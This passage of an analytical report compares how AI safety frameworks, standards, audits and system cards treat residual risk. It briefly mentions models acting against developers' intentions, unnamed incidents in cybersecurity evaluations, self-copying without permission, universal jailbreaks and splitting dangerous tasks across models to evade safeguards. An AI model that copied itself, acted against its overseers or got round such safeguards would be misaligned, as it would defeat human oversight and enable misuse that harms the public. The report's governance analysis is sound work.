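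Customers should also read the certificate's scope, because Clause 4.3 lets the organisation set the boundaries of its management system. A certificate might cover a company's customer-service chatbot but not its most advanced model. Yearly visits are infrequent for a company that releases a new model every few months.

| Document | Telling particular outsiders about residual risk | Publication | Check by outsiders |
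|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Implied, for users | Absent | Recommended, with internal experts as an alternative |
| Generative AI Profile | Implied, for users | Absent | Recommended, with internal experts as an alternative |
| AI 800-1, second draft | Recommended, for the supply chain | Recommended | Recommended, weakly |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (inferred from ISO 31000) | Recommended, for stakeholders | Absent | Absent |
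| ISO/IEC 42001 | Implied, for interested parties | Absent | Absent, except for certification |
| Seoul commitments | Recommended, for trusted actors | Required for the process, with exceptions | Recommended |
| EU Code | Required, for the AI Office | Required where necessary, as a summary | Required, with exemptions |

### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising another kind of outside check. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers. Companies set up internal controls to monitor their models, an internal team checks that the controls operate as intended, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a board committee receives the reports.

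The White House published deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

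None of these commitments mentions residual risk, a limit on it or a decision to accept it. The auditors are to assess whether the controls work, but they could do that with a month of red-teaming or by confirming that the monitoring software is running, and the published deadlines don't specify which. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to use. The auditors report to the board committee, and neither the four layers nor the deadlines include publishing the results. The accord may matter most for Meta and Nvidia, which have not signed the Code's safety chapter and made no firm promise at Seoul to allow outside testing.

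Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how companies should handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and could gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to audit them, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. ISO/IEC 17021-1 restricts that conflict by barring certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems. However, certification doesn't include a test of the model, whereas the accord calls for a judgement on whether controls work.

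An audit can combine an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Desai cites a joint service of this kind from the AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The testers repeat the technical tests every quarter.

### How much to publish

In its statement of residual risk, the invented developer admits that it has not tested whether a person can open several accounts. That admission is the most useful sentence in the statement for both a critic and a poisoner. Test results can be just as useful to an attacker. If all 12 successful requests concern the same poison, attackers could learn from a published breakdown which poison to ask about.

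Sharing the overall figure is much less dangerous, because knowing that the developer expects 0.023 poisonings a year doesn't help anyone commit one. In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers may want to share risk estimates for specific scenarios only with a limited group. This caution makes sense for an estimate attached to a detailed plan, since it could show attackers which plan is most likely to succeed, but it is a poor reason to withhold a total that covers every poison and method.

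Secrecy also has drawbacks. The company usually makes the first judgement about which details would help attackers, and it can use the same exception to hide an embarrassing result. Attackers can also learn a good deal about a filter by probing it, while customers and potential victims have no comparable way to discover what a company left out. Practice 7.1 of AI 800-1 sensibly recommends sharing as much detail about safeguards as possible without making them ineffective.

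The usual answer is tiered disclosure, in which readers receive more detail the more they need it and the better they can protect it. The invented developer could use four tiers:

| Reader | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| The public | The limit of 0.05, the estimate of 0.023 and its range, the kinds of mitigation, who accepted the risk, and when the decision lapses |
| Companies building on the model | The public version, plus the account limit and any other conditions they must preserve |
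| Outside evaluators | The companies' version, plus the test requests, the red team's methods and access to the model without safeguards |
| The AI Office | The full record, including results for each poison and every known weakness |

Tiered disclosure works only if the people with full access check the public version against the full record. The public has to trust that the withheld pages don't contradict the published ones, and the AI Office may not have enough staff to compare the two versions for every model. An outside evaluator who has read the full record could make the comparison instead, then publish a short statement on whether the public version represents the record fairly and what kinds of information the company removed.

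## What AI companies have published

The Model Reports that signatories of the EU Code send to the AI Office would be the best evidence of how companies handle residual risk, but the public receives at most a summary. Outsiders mostly have to rely on safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it will assess severe risks and decide whether to proceed. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a system card as a technical report on how a company developed, tested and deployed a particular system. These documents show what a company has promised and what it reports having done, but they don't prove what it actually did.

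### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The study comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes an earlier round of scores.

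Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its peers would score 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting what at least one of them already does. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, although they had promised at Seoul to do so.

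The low totals partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They did not align their criteria with the EU Code, so Anthropic's 34% does not measure its compliance with the Code. The scores on individual criteria are more useful here, because several of those criteria match demands in the seven documents.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Who scored it | Other companies |
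|---|---|---|---|
| A risk tolerance, at least in words, for each risk | 75% | Meta | Four score below 25% |
| A tolerance that combines probability and severity | 10% | Magic, Meta, OpenAI | No company does this |
| A numerical limit on failures of misuse safeguards | 10% or less | No company stands out | No company sets one |
| Proof that misuse safeguards meet their thresholds | 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | All score lower |
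| Reasons why residual risk stays below the tolerance | 50% | Google DeepMind | Six score 10% or less |
| A policy to halt if safeguards fall short | 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | All score 25% or less |
| A protocol for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Cohere and xAI score 10% |

The companies describe how they will make a decision much better than they describe the evidence they will base it on. Six set clear criteria for when a model may proceed and specify who decides. None sets a measurable limit on how often its safeguards may fail. One example of such a limit, from Stelling and colleagues, is a requirement that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed.

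Some companies put numbers on harm. OpenAI counts an outcome as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI uses a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both thresholds define how bad an outcome would be, but not what probability of it is acceptable. A reader can't tell whether either company would release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing such harm, or would insist on 1 in a million. The invented developer does limit how often harm may occur, to 0.05 serious incidents a year, though for a much smaller harm.

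Google DeepMind scores highest for the reasons it gives, because it explains why models with particular capabilities need particular levels of protection against theft. But it scores only 10% for its risk tolerance, because its thresholds refer to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe". Its explanation can show that stronger security is sensible, but not that the remaining risk is low enough. Meta similarly aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels" before release but does not define "moderate".

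CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote when the Code came out that companies' thresholds for acceptable risk appeared to be "almost universally undefined". It argued that this leaves each company free to decide at deployment, when commercial interests are strongest, how much risk to impose on society.

### Who decides, and who can object

OpenAI's framework comes closest to separating the estimate of residual risk from the decision to accept it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, assesses "any post-safeguards residual risks" and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. A committee of the board can reverse the decision. The weakness is that the leadership can decide without the group's participation, including when it is in a hurry, which is when an independent opinion would be most useful.

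In the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer receive one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The officer's duties include approving relevant training and deployment decisions. It is unclear whether the officer is a decision-maker or a check on the decision-makers, roles that one person can't easily combine.

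Responsibility is harder to trace at other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Its reviewers also criticised xAI for having no defined decision-maker and no advisory or audit body, and concluded that xAI's thresholds were effectively non-binding. A company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without defining a decision-maker would fail the standard's approval requirement, but it could still follow most of the advice in AI 800-1.

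### What a framework score can't show

A framework's score can be too low if the company has strong internal practices that it doesn't publish, or too high if the company publishes impressive promises and doesn't keep them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They add that they checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could therefore earn a high score for defining a capability threshold that is far too lenient.

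They also had to make many judgement calls, such as whether a passage "partially" or "moderately" addresses a criterion. One researcher scored most criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more then checked the results. SaferAI had helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The study discloses this, but G42's rank should be treated with some caution because a framework written with the scorers' help is likely to address what they look for.

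xAI shows how far conduct can depart from a policy. It released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why xAI removed them. Whatever the reason, outsiders could no longer hold the model to limits that it had already exceeded.

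### Promises that weakened by 2026

A Future of Life Institute panel of seven experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The evidence included system cards, research papers, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Two of the six graded areas directly concern residual risk.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
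| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral AI | F | F |

These grades are based on more kinds of evidence than SaferAI's percentages, but they are harder to reproduce. The reviewers could weigh the indicators however they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful. Some companies rank differently under the two approaches. SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while the institute's panel put Google DeepMind clearly ahead.

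The panel's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models came close to specified danger levels. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary. Under version 3 of its framework, from February 2026, it would instead consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. The panel said OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitment.

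The institute is not a neutral observer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". But anyone can check the institute's finding by comparing the old and new versions of a framework. Signs of the change were also visible earlier, in the versions that SaferAI scored, which already let Anthropic and OpenAI take competitors' weaker safeguards into account. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, its own model would add little risk, and it might then lower its own requirements.

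This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it can hide the total risk in the same way. The panel warned of a "race to the bottom". All four companies promised at Seoul to stop if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do, but a company can write such an exception into its own thresholds. The Code's rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks is harder for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to avoid because they, unlike Meta, have signed the Code, and the AI Office will see their criteria.

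The panel credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with testing helpful-only versions of their models, which can supply pre-mitigation results. It found larger gaps elsewhere:

- No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the panel assessed. In such a trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. The results could improve on guesses like the invented developer's assumption that one in 1,000 of the people its model helps will cause an incident.
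- Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Where outsiders did test models, some were paid by the developer.
- OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. It was the only company to disclose how the two were timed, so others may do the same or worse. Since the Code's acceptance rule covers internal use, a signatory in this position would have to judge the risk acceptable before it had the outsiders' results.

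### From "very low" to "low" at Anthropic

In its system cards from the summer of 2026, Anthropic rates alignment risk, which is roughly the risk that a model causes catastrophic harm by acting against its developers' intentions. The rating is a stated residual risk that readers can follow from one model to the next.

In June, Anthropic released a single model in two forms. According to the card for both, Fable 5, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. The card's summary first rated the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match a later section of the card. The mistake was in the rating that most readers would remember, and the word "low" would not have alerted them to it.

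Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, also rates the alignment risk as "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The rating alone would not show that the risk had risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, compares the model with Fable 5, whose risk the company had rated as very low. It argues that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

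The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 then raised the residual risk rating to "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to its greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, and refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report. The change resembles the upper-end rule for safety margins, since greater uncertainty was enough to worsen the rating.

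But the wording doesn't show how much the estimate changed. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. If the incidents also make Anthropic less certain about Fable 5, the comparison that supported the "very low" rating for Opus 5 is weaker than it was in July.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, describes Fable and Mythos as the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers that screen for dangerous content. Running the same dangerous tasks on both would show the classifiers' effect. Mythos may still have some refusal training, so it isn't necessarily the version with the fewest safeguards. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations. Like the comparison between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, this shows how capability grew between two models but doesn't measure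 the safeguards' effect.

Anthropic accepted the risk of releasing Fable 5, but within days of the release the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Of the seven documents, only the EU Code provides for a government to overrule an acceptance decision in this way, through the powers that the AI Act gives the AI Office.

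### Checking the safeguards themselves

An outsider with ordinary access to a model can test its safeguards without relying on the company's account. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, did this with four leading models under identical conditions, estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published on 29 July 2026, reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of a Google model and an xAI model failed at low cost.

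SaferAI gave the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 40% each for their measures against misuse. In FAR.AI's test, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, but Google's didn't. The comparison is rough, because SaferAI scored policies from 2025 and FAR.AI tested products in mid-2026. Even so, a customer who used the framework scores to choose between the three companies would not have seen the difference in their safeguards.

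"Held" means that FAR.AI's testers did not get through with their methods and budget, and a better-funded group might. The test also covers only misuse, so it can't confirm or refute Anthropic's rating of alignment risk. The attacker's cost is still a useful measure, for the same reason that the hours of effort are useful in the UK institute's example safety case.

### METR's model section on mitigation effectiveness

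A company that wants to improve its framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written from the perspective of an imaginary developer and based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. METR has placed the template in the public domain, but cautions that it may not fully comply with the Code and isn't necessarily METR's idea of a perfect framework.

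In the section "Mitigation effectiveness", the developer commits to testing each mitigation with a breadth and depth that match how much its decision to accept the risk relies on it. It will attack the mitigations with jailbreaks and fine-tuning, using techniques that are at least state of the art, and will proceed only if the mitigations are robust enough. The tests are meant to establish the same three things the Code lists.

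The section summarizes the Code accurately and, like the Code, doesn't specify which result would be good enough. A company could copy the section word for word and still score 10% or less on SaferAI's criterion for numerical limits.

The template comes closer to a pass mark in its tier for chemical and biological weapons. The tier begins when a model significantly improves a non-expert's chances of making a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Before releasing such a model, the developer must verify that "thousands of hours of red-teaming" can't find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards in general. A model can clearly fail this test. But the poisoner in the running example needs instructions for only one poison and could get them without a universal jailbreak, so a model could pass METR's test and still be too dangerous for the invented developer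 to release.

METR's template lists ways in which safeguards fail. For example, someone may split a dangerous task into innocent-looking parts and give them to different models, or a company may ban a user only after the harm is done. METR also warns in a note that the mitigations listed for a tier may not be sufficient for it.

The invented developer could fill the gap by working backwards from its limit. With 200 would-be poisoners a year, four tries each and one incident for every 1,000 people helped, the estimate must be no higher than 0.025 to pass the doubling rule. It therefore needs a success rate *p* for which:

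200 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^4) × 1/1,000 ≤ 0.025

This gives a maximum *p* of about 3.3%. In a test of 400 requests, the model may help with 13 but not with 14. The developer could then add a sentence to METR's section:

> Before release, the model with all its safeguards on must help with no more than 13 of 400 dangerous requests that were not used to train either the model or the filter. If it helps with more, the developer will not release the model until after changing the mitigations and repeating the test with new requests.

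The actual result was 12, so the model would pass by one request. The limit also depends on every guess in the formula. But it gives critics and regulators a specific number to dispute, and it would be awkward to change after a bad result. The developer would need a similar limit for its identity checks, since the calculation assumes people can't get extra tries by opening more accounts.

The template also addresses the problem the Opus 5 comparison raises. If a developer judged a model safe by comparing it with an older one that later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another reference or carry out the full assessment. Six months is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks or months, but it is better than leaving the old rating in place indefinitely.

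METR based an earlier version of the template on the Code's third draft, and records in the changelog that the final text no longer requires companies to define their acceptance criteria in advance. This corrects CSET's statement that companies must define the criteria "preemptively" and so can't adjust their tolerance before a deployment decision. The changelog also lists reduced requirements for public transparency.

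### Reasons for leaving details out

Companies and their defenders give several reasons why the companies commit to so little in public, including that the science is too immature. Cohere excludes some risks, such as a model copying itself without permission, because it says studies of their likelihood lack mature methods. Google DeepMind attaches no acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misalignment because it considers those thresholds exploratory. Both companies describe the state of the research honestly, but immature science is a reason for a wider safety margin. A company that sets no limit because it can't measure a risk well will still release models that carry the risk.

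Another explanation is security, for which both METR's template and the Code allow redactions. But companies differ widely in what they consider safe to publish. Amazon describes its protections against theft over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses, and Stelling and colleagues give it 74% for this. On the same criterion they give 0% to xAI, which says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Naming a well-known encryption standard gives a thief very little help, so security can't explain most of the difference. It is a much better reason for withholding known weaknesses.

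Legal liability probably matters more than companies admit. SB 53, a Californian law, requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A promise that a company "may consider" a pause "as appropriate" is much harder to violate than a precise limit, so the law rewards vagueness unless it also requires specific commitments. Stelling and colleagues reply that exposure to liability is part of the accountability that frameworks exist to provide. That is true, but it won't persuade a company's lawyers. The obvious remedy is a minimum standard for the content of frameworks, such as the Code's measurable tiers.

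Independent audits could make up for some of the missing detail, because an auditor can check a company's practice without publishing its secrets. For that to work, auditors have to examine the risk itself and be free to publish their conclusions. Anthropic's framework provided for an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is close to what an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does. G42 promised annual external audits of compliance with its framework. All twelve companies scored 0% on the criterion of promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.
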